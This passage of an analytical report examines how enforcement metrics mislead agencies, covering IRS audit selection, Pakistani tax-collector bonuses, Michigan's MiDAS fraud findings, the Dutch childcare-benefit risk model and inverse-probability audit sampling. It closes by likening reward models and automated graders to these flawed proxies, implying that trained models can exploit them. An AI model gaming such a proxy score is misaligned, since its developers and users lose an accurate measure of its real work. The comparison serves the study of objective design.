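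The change in who claims the children is also ambiguous. The right parent may now be claiming the child, or a family that lost the credit through one relative may have switched to another who was no more entitled to it.

It is unclear from the audits who was entitled to the EITC, because so many ended without an adequate reply. The credit's overall error rate is not much help either, because the IRS chose claimants who looked riskier than others.

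How much this matters depends on the share of dropouts who were entitled to the credit. Suppose 100 people each stop claiming $3,000 a year. The Treasury saves $300,000 a year. If 60 of them were never entitled to the credit, $180,000 of that is a correct saving, and the other $120,000 is money the remaining 40 were entitled to. An agency that counts wrong payments and missed entitlements equally would value the result at $60,000. If only 40 had never been entitled, it would count a loss of $60,000, though the Treasury would still save $300,000.

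Guyton and colleagues found that EITC mail audits continue to save money after they close, which would move them up the list if the IRS ranked audits by their total effect on the budget. But if the goal were for people to pay what they owe and receive what they are due, the same findings would be a reason to move these audits down, at least where many people never reply. The IRS could find out which ranking is right by investigating a random sample of unanswered cases in person.

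### Barring managers from counting revenue

Di Porto and colleagues point out that the cutoff rule also makes it difficult for an agency to decide how to judge its examiners. If the agency rewards examiners for the evasion they uncover, they will neglect the honest people below the cutoff and audit those above it. If it gives them no reward, they may not bother to audit anyone.

Rewarding examiners for each cheater they catch, whatever the amount, can work better than rewarding them for the money they recover, even if the agency cares only about money. The evidence from INPS was consistent with auditors trying to catch as many cheating firms as possible.

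In the United States, section 1204 of the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998 bars managers from evaluating enforcement staff by records of enforcement results, such as dollars assessed, dollars collected or the number of seizures. It also bars them from setting or suggesting quotas for these results. Congress passed the law after Senate hearings in 1997 at which taxpayers and IRS employees described aggressive collection and pressure to produce good enforcement numbers.

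A manager may still review an individual case and ask whether the employee used good judgment. The law also requires the IRS to evaluate all employees on whether they treat taxpayers fairly, and requires supervisors to certify every quarter whether anyone has used enforcement results improperly.

The ban covered 37,062 employees in September 2024, according to TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025). Inspectors searched 3,598 evaluation files for risky words and phrases and found 766 uses. They read each in context and concluded that none violated the ban. In the reviews for fiscal years 2021 to 2023, they had found 12, 13 and 7 violations.

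The clean result is limited evidence of compliance, because the files came from three units that employ only about a tenth of the staff covered by the ban. None came from the small-business division, which employs half of the covered staff. A search of written evaluations would also miss a manager who tells an examiner in conversation to bring in more money.

The inspectors found more problems with the law's other requirements. In a random sample of 142 personnel files, 29 lacked properly signed or stored records showing that the employee had received the fair-treatment standard. Seventeen managers had missed 21 quarterly certifications, though the IRS disputed this finding because its policy allows managers to certify a quarter late.

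Section 1204 limits how managers judge employees but does not appear to limit what a selection model may maximize. A manager who told examiners to aim for $1 million in adjustments would break the law. Without such a target, examiners have no personal reason to inflate adjustments, which is the abuse the law most directly prevents. But the IRS can still pursue revenue when it chooses whom to audit. It can rank returns by expected adjustment and assign examiners the top ones.

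### Paying collectors by revenue in Pakistan

Some economists have proposed rewarding enforcement results instead. Andreoni and colleagues describe a scheme by Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee to solve the commitment problem. The government pays a tax agency for using its full audit budget when the audits produce no fines, and in proportion to the fines when they do. Taxpayers know that the agency would profit from catching them, so they follow the cutoff rule and fines are rare. Andreoni and colleagues warn that the scheme ignores corruption.

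Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2015), in *Tax farming redux*, tested performance pay in Punjab, Pakistan. They randomly assigned 482 property tax units to one of three performance pay schemes or to a control group. After two years, revenue was about 10% higher in the units with performance pay than in the control group. The scheme that paid purely for revenue raised it the most, by about 14%, with little loss in taxpayers' satisfaction.

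However, most property owners in the units with performance pay did not pay more tax. They reported higher bribes instead, and the added revenue came from a small number of properties whose tax rose sharply. Khan and colleagues attribute this to collectors' stronger bargaining position.

For example, suppose an owner owes 10,000 rupees, and the collector offers to record only 4,000 in return for a bribe. The owner saves 6,000 rupees in tax, and if the two split the gain equally, the bribe is 3,000. Now suppose the collector earns a bonus of 30% of the tax collected. Recording the lower amount costs the collector 1,800 rupees in bonus, so the joint gain falls to 4,200. The collector wants half of that gain plus compensation for the lost bonus, so the bribe rises to 3,900. The government still receives 4,000 rupees in tax, but now has to pay a bonus on it.

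For another owner, the bonus may end the bribery. If the owner and the tax official together value the risk of being caught at 5,000 rupees, a bribe was worthwhile when their joint gain was 6,000 but is not when it is 4,200. That owner now pays the full 10,000 rupees. The government's accounts would show the additional 6,000 from this owner but not the extra 900 that the first owner paid in bribes. The researchers could learn about that only by surveying property owners.

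## Michigan and the Netherlands: automated detection of benefit fraud

Like Punjab's property tax accounts, the records of Michigan's unemployment agency and the Dutch tax authority left out much of the harm that enforcement caused. Both agencies used computers to look for people who had wrongly received benefits. Both treated people who did not reply, or could not send enough proof, as if they had done wrong.

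### Michigan: from a data mismatch to a penalty

People who receive unemployment benefits in Michigan must report any wages they earn in the same weeks. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process claims and search for fraud. Five people the agency had accused of fraud sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked in a 2020 ruling, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

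MiDAS compared employers' wage records with benefit claims and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records did not match. People who had chosen electronic notices had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. One yes-or-no question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling. Fraud requires intent, which the software had no means of assessing. If no reply came in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the person also indicated that any mistake was unintentional.

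MiDAS then sent notices and a bill. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it requested the seizure of her tax refunds, and if that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages. The penalty was twice the overpayment if the overpayment was under $500, and four times if it was $500 or more. The fourfold penalty was the highest in the country, according to Government Technology. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, got a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She had not answered a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account almost a year after her benefits ended.

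A mismatch could also arise when nobody had done anything wrong. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for the first seven weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims $350 a week for the other six. Her employer truthfully reports $9,100 for the quarter. If the agency spreads this evenly over 13 weeks, she appears to have earned $700 in every week that she claimed benefits. The agency would then demand that she repay the $2,100 in benefits, plus an $8,400 penalty.

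The agency did average wages in this way. According to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the practice accounted for 72% of the reversals at one stage of a later review. The US Department of Labor had disallowed it by then.

There were many innocent reasons for not replying. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it often contacted people who no longer received benefits and had no reason to check their accounts. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarized allegations that it sent some questionnaires to dormant accounts and failed to send others at all. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, had moved. The post office returned several of the agency's letters, but the state still took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. (She accepted that she had misreported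 her wages, but said it was a mistake.)

The agency had wanted more findings of fraud. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, advised it to "reverse the current Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. CSG also suggested offering fewer answers that would clear a claimant, and averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better information. But it recommended that an examiner review each decision and that the form explain the accusation more clearly. The agency left out both safeguards, and its new questionnaire did not warn people that failing to respond would count as fraud.

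### How many findings survived review

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. By then MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency first reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

The 93% figure is quoted most often, but the full review gave a lower one. The review covered everyone who had received a fraud penalty between October 2013 and August 2015 and had not appealed. The table uses the results in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), with totals calculated from its rounded percentages.

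| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Cases referred to an investigator had a much lower error rate, though investigators may have received the stronger cases. A reversal rate of 44% is still very high. One reason may be that staff could decide cases using the same rules as the software. Human review adds little if the examiner, like the software, must find fraud whenever a questionnaire goes unanswered.

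The state auditor found that judges had upheld only 8% of fraud findings on appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with good evidence are more likely to appeal, so the share of all findings that were wrong may be lower than 92%.

The agency's main defense was that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The distinction is reasonable, and it means a reversal doesn't prove the original claim was correct. However, the penalty applied only to intentional fraud, so for Cahoo the distinction made a difference of $28,380. The defense also fits poorly with the agency's earlier statement about averaged wages, because a quarterly total cannot show that someone worked in a particular week. In those cases the agency often lacked evidence of an overpayment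 as well as of intent.

Sharon Moffett-Massey, who directed the agency from April 2014, offered a different defense, saying that no one had automated such decisions before and that staff had no reason to think the rules forbade it. In September 2015 a Labor Department official told her that a computer could not make fraud findings and that each one required a full investigation. She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation that November, according to a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that the agency had not listened.

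### The penalty fund and the courts

The penalties went into a state fund whose balance grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $160.1 million in 2018, according to *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019). MiDAS was only part of the reason for this growth. The balance had already reached $35.1 million before the system launched, partly because the state was spending very little of the money. The fund also receives penalties from employers, and Gielczyk writes that nobody knows how much came from people who were wrongly accused.

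Annual revenue is a better measure than the fund's balance. Revenue was $26.7 million in the last fiscal year before MiDAS, $61.0 million in fiscal 2016 and $31.2 million in fiscal 2017. The peak came after the automatic findings had stopped, which is plausible because the state collects penalties long after it imposes them. In 2015 lawmakers allowed the fund to pay for job training, and they later used it to replace $19.5 million of general state money. The court record describes pressure to find more fraud but no revenue target, though by then the state budget benefited from the penalties.

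In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting until staff had reviewed each case, the Associated Press (2017) reported. That August the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, or about $470 per reversal. The average is presumably this low because the state never collected most of what it billed.

Grant Bauserman's case shows that answering the agency did not always help. It billed him $19,910 in December 2014, and he protested on time. It still seized his tax refund the following June, then accepted in September that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned his money. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people in his position could sue the state for damages under its constitution. The state settled that October for $20 million. An earlier decision had limited the class to people from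 whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). Many of the people MiDAS accused in its first year therefore could not share in the settlement.

The federal lawsuit achieved less. The contractors argued that MiDAS used no artificial intelligence and that the agency alone had set the rules. The district court let the claims continue because the complaint was about rigid rules and poor notice, regardless of how simple the software was. But it refused to certify a class. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023), an appeals court granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices months or years before they lost any money. The court did not decide whether those notices were adequate, but it found that no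 earlier case had clearly established that they were inadequate.

### The Dutch risk model

In the Netherlands, about 583,000 households receive a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. A branch of the tax authority pays the benefit in advance, before it can check most claims, and recovers any overpayment later. From 2011, the branch focused more and more on fraud, especially after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to register for benefits and kept the money.

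*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020) reports the Dutch data protection authority's investigation into how the tax authority processed the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. The tax authority had used a risk model since 2013 to choose which applications and changes its staff should check. The model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications to produce a scorecard, which assigned points for a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Each month the model gave every application a score between 0 and 1, and staff checked those with the highest scores but could not see why the model had selected them.

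One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. According to the head of the benefits branch, not being Dutch raised the score, but never enough on its own to make it high. On the scorecard for May 2018, one value of this indicator added 8 points and the other subtracted 1. Missing or unknown nationality also added 8 points, so a gap in the government's data could raise an applicant's risk score.

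The model had no indicator for legal residence, which weakens any argument that nationality mattered because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country legally. The regulator concluded that a less intrusive method had been available and that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority removed it in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. Whether an indicator helps predict errors does not determine whether it is lawful or discriminatory, so predictive accuracy was a poor safeguard here.

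In July 2017, the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for checks. The head of the benefits branch acknowledged in 2019 that its earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete. In a 2021 letter (*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*), the Dutch State Secretary for Finance accepted the regulator's conclusions.

### How much harm came from the model

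A high score had limited direct consequences. The tax authority could delay the payment and ask the parent for documents. Its stated aim was to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large repayments at the end of the year.

The repayments were large because of how the authority and the courts applied the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and the authority demanded the whole benefit back from those who could not prove they had paid their full share. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent can prove that she paid only €1,800 of her €2,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, the benefit would fall to five sixths of the €11,800 in documented payments, and she would repay €167. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would repay €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until October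 2019.

Many of the best-known cases began with a special team that looked for organized fraud, not with the model. The team often investigated childcare agencies, so parents could come under suspicion because of the agency they used. The tax authority told the regulator that the team did not use the model to choose its cases. The team did sometimes look up risk scores to add to a tip it had already received.

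Staff also used nationality directly. In July 2013 an employee requested a monthly count of benefit applicants by nationality, to spot sudden increases. After a tip about an agency, staff routinely looked up the nationalities of its customers, and in two investigations they requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality. The regulator found this discriminatory too. It could not establish how often the monthly counts took place, because an employee had deleted the files, citing privacy rules.

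If the authority had picked applications at random, parents with small gaps in their records would still have faced full recovery. The model influenced which parents had to produce those records, and the nationality indicator made non-Dutch parents more likely to be selected. But the evidence suggests that the recovery rule and the pursuit of whole groups of parents were the main causes of the financial ruin. Other reviewers also mostly blamed people. The national ombudsman found in 2017 that the authority had been disproportionately harsh, and a later advisory committee concluded that it had knowingly exceeded the limits of enforcement.

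Savings targets also contributed. The 2010 coalition agreement set a target of €180 million for fighting social security fraud, according to *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s.* (Van Baarle, 2025), a parliamentary motion that cites the official inquiry and asks the government to stop using such targets. The inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that budget cuts and perverse incentives had made fraud policy harsher. The cuts also led agencies to adopt "business cases," which weighed the proceeds of enforcement against its cost.

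The model's designers trained it to predict whether an application was incorrect rather than to raise money, much like the American models that count wrong returns. The financial pressure affected what officials did once they had a suspect.

The inquiry blamed all three branches of government, since parliament passed the laws and judges upheld the harshest reading of them. An earlier parliamentary inquiry had found violations of basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet of the time called this a black page in the history of Dutch government and resigned in January 2021. The government has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. Many have waited years for a decision on their further losses.

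### When silence counts as a success

Michigan's rule made the number of frauds found depend on how many people failed to answer. Let *p* be the share of accused people who committed fraud and *a* the share who answer. If the agency judges every answer correctly, and guilty and innocent people are equally likely to reply, then

share recorded as fraud = (1 − a) + a × p

Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 committed fraud.

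| Share who answer | Frauds recorded | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 190 | 90 |
| 60% | 460 | 360 |
| 30% | 730 | 630 |

The system's results appear to improve as fewer of its letters arrive. If none arrived, it would record 1,000 frauds, and every accusation would end in a finding of fraud. The penalties charged would also rise, whether or not anyone paid them. A manager who saw only these figures would have no reason to correct an old address, and might well conclude that the mismatches were excellent evidence of fraud.

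Silence is usually weak evidence of fraud, although someone who has cheated may prefer not to reply. Suppose the questionnaire goes to 1,000 people, 100 of whom are guilty, and 90% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent ignore it. Then 90 guilty people and 540 innocent ones stay silent, so silence raises the probability of fraud only from 10% to about 14%.

The damage can spread if an agency trains a model on such results. The model would learn to recognize people who move often, have outdated accounts or struggle with official letters, and the agency would send more letters to people like them, creating a feedback loop. MiDAS did not learn from its findings, but the Dutch model learned from past decisions. If officials had recorded missing documents as incorrect applications, the model would have learned this error. The regulator did not examine how accurate the model's training examples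 were.

IRS mail audits are milder. The agency usually disallows a credit without accusing the claimant of fraud, and claimants are responsible for proving that they qualify. But Guyton and colleagues found that claimants lose for lack of an adequate reply in up to 75% of EITC mail audits. Each loss still counts as an adjustment, which lowers the no-change rate and adds to detected evasion, whether or not the family was entitled to the money.

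Some of these families were entitled to the credit. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported in 2004 that 43% of people who asked the IRS to reconsider an EITC audit received more of the credit. In 2007 it found that claimants with a representative were nearly twice as likely to keep the credit as those without one. Neither figure applies to everyone who doesn't respond, because people with good cases are more likely to ask for reconsideration or find help. But a representative can't change where a child lived last year, so if help changes the result, some of the original adjustments depended on how well people handled the paperwork.

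The IRS can reasonably argue that it cannot pay every claim that nobody will document, and Michigan could likewise argue that it had to do something about claimants who never replied. These arguments may justify withholding a payment for a time, but they don't justify counting the case as evasion or fraud. An agency could report unanswered cases separately from cases in which it examined evidence, and list returned mail as the agency's own failure.

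## Selecting audits for revenue while still measuring the whole population

The cases an agency investigates may not represent the whole population. The IRS runs research audits to measure compliance and operational audits to find unpaid tax. In work with the IRS presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2023, Henderson and colleagues asked whether a single procedure could select all audits for both purposes. It can if it selects returns partly at random and the agency knows each return's probability of selection.

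### Weighting audits by their chance of selection

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 returns, can audit 30, and has a model that sorts the returns into three risk groups. It audits ten returns from each group, and each set of ten is typical of its group.

| Group | Returns | Average error | Audits | Errors found | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 900 | $100 | 10 | $1,000 | 90 | $90,000 |
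| Medium risk | 90 | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 | 9 | $90,000 |
| High risk | 10 | $10,000 | 10 | $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| All | 1,000 | $280 | 30 | $111,000 | | $280,000 |

The simple average of the 30 audits is $3,700, which is 13 times the true average of $280. Each low-risk return had a one in 90 chance of selection, so each audit of a low-risk return should count for 90 returns. With these weights, the total is $280,000 and the average is the correct $280.

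If the agency audited the 30 riskiest returns instead, it would find $120,000 but learn nothing about the 900 low-risk returns, which contain almost a third of all the errors. Measuring the whole population therefore costs the agency $9,000, or 7.5% of that $120,000. Thirty audits chosen completely at random would find about $8,400 on average and would miss all ten high-risk returns about three-quarters of the time.

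This method is called inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated average = (1/N) × Σ rᵢ/pᵢ over the audited returns

Here *N* is the number of returns, *rᵢ* is the adjustment to return *i*, and *pᵢ* is that return's chance of selection. The estimate is correct on average because each return adds *rᵢ/pᵢ* with probability *pᵢ* and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is *rᵢ*. This is true however bad the model is, as long as the agency knows every *pᵢ* and none of them is zero.

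An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a given year. Suppose 18 of the 900 low-risk returns contain errors of $5,000 and the rest contain none. Ten audits will miss all 18 about 82% of the time, and the agency will then estimate an average of $190. If the audits catch one, it counts for 90 returns and the estimate rises to $640. The agency could steady the estimate by auditing more low-risk returns, but it would find less money.

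### Adaptive Bin Sampling

Henderson and colleagues call their procedure Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS). Each year, the agency goes through these steps:

1. It uses a random forest, trained on earlier audits, to predict the adjustment for every return.
2. It audits the returns with the highest predictions outright. In the versions that did best, these were 80% of all audits, or 480 out of 600.
3. It turns the other predictions into scores that set how strongly a lottery will favor risky returns. One version uses exp(α × r̂), where r̂ is the prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is 0, every return gets the same score. If α is 5, the highest possible score is about 148 times the lowest.
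4. It groups returns with similar scores into bins.
5. It gives each bin a chance in the lottery proportional to its average score, and can set a minimum so that no bin's chance is too small.
6. For each of the remaining 120 audits, it draws a bin and then picks a return at random from that bin.
7. It weights the results to estimate the population average, then retrains the forest on all the audits so far.

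For a return in the lottery, the chance of selection is

p = m × π / n

where *m* is the number of lottery audits, π is the bin's chance in each draw and *n* is the number of returns in the bin. Suppose a bin of 6,000 low-risk returns has a 5% chance in each of 120 draws. Each return then has a 0.1% chance of an audit, and each audit counts for 1,000 returns. In a bin of 500 riskier returns with a 50% chance, each return has a 12% chance and each audit counts for about eight. Returns that the agency audits outright count once.

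The agency fixes the bins' chances before the lottery and does not revise them between draws, so it can calculate every weight exactly. This is difficult with some other ways of exploring. Thompson sampling, for example, draws a random estimate of each adjustment, based on the model's uncertainty, and selects the highest estimates. Henderson and colleagues tried it on census data, with people's incomes in place of adjustments. They simulated each round 1,000 times to estimate the chances of selection, but about 75% of those chances came out as zero, which made weighting impossible.

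ABS also limits the feedback loop from selective labels, because returns with low scores still have a chance of being audited. If an audit uncovers the house painter's hidden $10,000, that audit represents up to 1,000 returns in the estimate, and the agency can use it to train the following year's forest. A poor forest reduces revenue and makes the estimate less precise, but it does not bias the estimate.

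### Nine simulated years of audits

To test ABS, the researchers treated the IRS's research audits for 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the true average adjustment. Each year, every method could choose 600 audits from a random 80% of that year's returns (about 11,300 on average). Results arrived a year late, so choices for 2008 could draw only on audits from 2006, and every method had to select randomly for the first two years. The researchers counted negative adjustments as zero, capped the largest 1%, and repeated the test on 20 subsamples.

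The paper compares ABS with several other methods. Greedy selection always audits the returns with the highest predicted adjustments. Epsilon-greedy selection chooses a small share of audits at random, here 10%, and the rest greedily. Optimistic selection raises the scores of returns whose adjustments are hard to predict. These methods normally estimate the population average from the forest's predictions for every return, but an agency using epsilon-greedy selection can also estimate it from the random audits alone.

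In the table, bias is the distance between the average estimate and the truth. Spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across subsamples. Both are percentages of the true average.

| Method | Adjustments found over nine years | Bias | Spread | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| ABS, more weight on revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
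| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| ABS, more weight on precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The revenue-focused version of ABS found about 5% less than greedy selection and more than three times as much as random selection. The confidence intervals of all the methods except random selection overlapped, so the 5% is only a rough estimate of the price of exploration. (Estimates from random audits alone are unbiased in theory, and the researchers attribute the 4.3% in the table to the very small sample.)

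Exploration added little to the burden on people who had filed correctly. ABS led to about seven more no-change audits a year than greedy selection, while choosing every audit at random led to about 100 more.

The optimistic method shows that exploration can also be wasted. It audited people with higher incomes than greedy selection did but found no more tax. The researchers think this is because adjustments vary more among high earners, so their tax returns look uncertain even when further audits would do little to improve the predictions.

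Training the forest only on random audits, as the IRS does with DIF, reduced the amount found by between $1.3 million and $6.2 million over the nine years, compared with training it on every audit result. The researchers warn that adding operational audits to the training data could worsen existing biases unless the agency corrects for how it selected those audits.

### Is an unbiased estimate worth the extra noise?

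ABS had almost no bias, but its estimates varied much more than those of greedy selection. If the true average adjustment were $1,000, greedy estimates would be off by $164 on average, with a standard deviation of $88. ABS estimates would average within $4 of the truth, but their standard deviation would be $310, so an estimate of $700 or $1,300 would not be unusual. The typical error of a single estimate (the root mean square) was 34.2% for the revenue-focused version of ABS and 21.5% for greedy selection. An agency that needed a single year's estimate would therefore usually get a more accurate one from greedy selection, despite its bias.

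The usual argument for an unbiased estimate is that averaging over several years reduces random error but not bias. If errors are independent from year to year and the bias is constant, the figures in the table imply that ABS becomes more accurate than greedy selection once the agency averages about four years of estimates. To improve on epsilon-greedy selection with a model-based estimate, which had a typical error of only 10.5%, the agency would have to average about 25 years of estimates from the revenue-focused version of ABS, or about 15 from the precision-focused one. Part of the reason is that the forest draws on audits from earlier years, while ABS estimates each year's average from that year's audits alone.

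However, the researchers could measure the 6.1% bias of the epsilon-greedy estimate only because examiners had already audited every return in the test. A real agency would not know the size of its bias, which could also change when the agency retrained its model. Officials might mistake that change for a change in compliance. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates unacceptable for many government purposes if they are not guaranteed to be unbiased. Federal guidance from 2018 required statistically valid estimates of improper payments, with a margin of error of at most 3% for the improper payment rate, though later guidance gave agencies more discretion. With 600 audits, no method came near that precision for the average adjustment.

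Increasing the number of audits from 600 to 15,000 would reduce the spread of the ABS estimates from 31% to about 6% if nothing else changed, but it might not reduce the bias of the greedy estimates at all.

The design closest to current IRS practice sets aside some audits for a separate random sample. Setting aside 60 of the 600 audits produced a spread of 37.4%. Setting aside 120 reduced the spread to 29.9% but also reduced the adjustments found to $38.7 million. The precision-focused version of ABS did better than the 120-audit sample on both measures, with a spread of 24.5% and $40.5 million in adjustments. Setting aside 240 produced a smaller spread than ABS, 20.6%, but reduced the adjustments found to $33.1 million.

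ABS therefore seems to improve on running two separate programs, though the comparison may overstate its advantage. The researchers tried 480 combinations of settings for ABS and only eight for epsilon-greedy selection, and they picked the best using five subsamples of the same returns. An agency would have to choose its settings before seeing the results.

### A separate chance for every return

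ABS gives every return in a bin the same chance of selection, even if their predictions differ. Chugg, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation*, give each return its own chance. Entropy measures how evenly the chances are spread, and it is highest when they are all equal. The method chooses the chances that maximize

expected adjustments + β × entropy

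For a single audit, the solution makes each return's chance of selection proportional to exp(r̂/β). Suppose one return has a prediction r̂ of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and another has 0.1. If β is 0.2, the first is about 55 times as likely to be audited. If β is 0.8, it is less than three times as likely. For larger batches, the method scales up these chances, and a return whose chance would exceed 100% is certain to be audited. Chugg and colleagues say that an agency can choose β in advance, whereas the corresponding setting in ABS is hard to calibrate without experiments.

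Their mathematics also helps explain why measurement need not cost much revenue. The most precise weighted estimate comes from making each return's chance proportional to its adjustment. Suppose that in the earlier example every return has exactly its group's average error, and the agency audits all ten high-risk returns, nine of the 90 medium-risk ones and nine of the 900 low-risk ones. Each audit then adds the same weighted amount:

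$10,000/1 = $1,000/0.1 = $100/0.01 = $10,000

Whichever returns the lottery picks, the 28 audits give exactly the right estimate, $280,000. They also find $109,900, compared with $118,000 for the 28 riskiest returns. Real agencies do not know the adjustments in advance, and their predictions are often poor. When Chugg and colleagues sampled in proportion to predictions, the estimates were precise, but the selected audits yielded much less than those chosen by the other targeted methods.

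They tested their approach on two census surveys, a voter turnout experiment and a set of insurance claims. In the census data, the task was to find people with high incomes while estimating the average income. For the same reward, entropy regularization mostly produced steadier estimates than ABS, and weighting kept the bias low.

The researchers also tried a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts with the model's prediction for every case and corrects those predictions using weighted results from the sampled cases. It was less biased than the model alone but more biased than simple weighting. Some of the model's errors remain because the sampling procedure only approximates each case's intended chance of selection.

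None of these datasets contained tax returns. Henderson and colleagues found the IRS data less predictable than one of the census surveys, so the improvement over ABS could be smaller for audits.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated agency audited about one return in 19, while the IRS audits roughly one in 300. This probably made greedy selection look better than it would in practice. The forest's predictions were so noisy that greedy selection still picked many returns like those a random sample would contain, so it explored somewhat without being designed to. The researchers warn that this exploration may not be enough with a larger population.

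The test also probably understated the cost of random audits, because the research program deliberately includes many high-income returns. In 2014 the average adjustment in its sample was $5,024, compared with $1,218 after weighting the sample to represent all taxpayers. A random audit of an ordinary taxpayer would therefore find about a quarter as much as one drawn from that year's sample, so the IRS would give up more revenue for each random audit.

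A bigger obstacle to merging the two programs is that their audits differ. The simulation used adjustments from nearly line-by-line examinations, but operational audits usually cover only a few issues. Suppose examiners in the first example asked the ten high-risk taxpayers about a single credit and found only $4,000 of the $10,000 that each owed. The weighted estimate would fall from $280 to $220, even though the agency had calculated each return's chance of selection correctly. To avoid this, the IRS would have to examine every selected return thoroughly or estimate what the narrower audits missed. Thorough audits take longer, and the simulation limited the number of audits rather than the hours they took. Even thorough examiners miss some income, so the method gives an unbiased estimate of what they would find, which may be well below what people owe.

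As in the earlier simulations, taxpayers could not react, because Henderson and colleagues left deterrence out of their model. They suggest that a lottery could help with deterrence because everyone has some chance of an audit, but a chance of one in 1,000 seems unlikely to worry many people.

Low-risk taxpayers are less likely to be audited under the lottery than under uniform random selection with the same number of audits. In the first example, their chance is 1.1%, compared with 3% if the agency picks all 30 returns at random.

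### What the IRS has adopted

Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS would not directly use any model from their study but was drawing on this and related research to improve audit selection. The agency does not appear to have adopted ABS since then. Johnson writes that a research program he started at the IRS, which uses machine learning to identify underreported tax more accurately, is still running.

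The redesigned research audits also combine random and targeted selection but remain separate from operational audits. According to GAO, the IRS draws the 1,500 random returns from groups based on how much an audit might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of noncompliance. It picks the other 2,500 because they are likely to have large adjustments.

If the IRS picks the 2,500 by a fixed rule, it could treat them like the returns that ABS audits outright, counting each one once and using the random sample to represent the rest. This would not work if staff changed the list by judgment without recording how. Officials told GAO that even with better targeting, the smaller samples will make the overall tax gap estimate less certain.

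The IRS stopped using its traditional sampling method after tax year 2019, before evaluating the replacement. It wrote an evaluation plan in October 2024, but GAO still considered the plan incomplete in its latest update, which covers events up to August 2025. Under the plan, the agency will consider factors including the number of no-change audits, how well the models predicted that number, and the size of adjustments.

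No-change rates and average adjustments are poor measures of a research sample. If the IRS audited only the returns most likely to contain large errors, it would probably do very well on both and learn nothing about most taxpayers. The IRS has the data for a better test, because for tax year 2019 it drew 4,000 returns by the traditional method and 1,500 by the new random method. It could use each sample to estimate that year's underreporting, then compare the two samples' estimates, margins of error and audit costs.

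## What the cases imply for the objectives given to AI systems

Like tax agencies, developers of AI systems have to choose something they can measure. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a set of automated tests or a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Either way, the score is a proxy and can fail in most of the ways a tax agency's measures do.

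### Noisy scores

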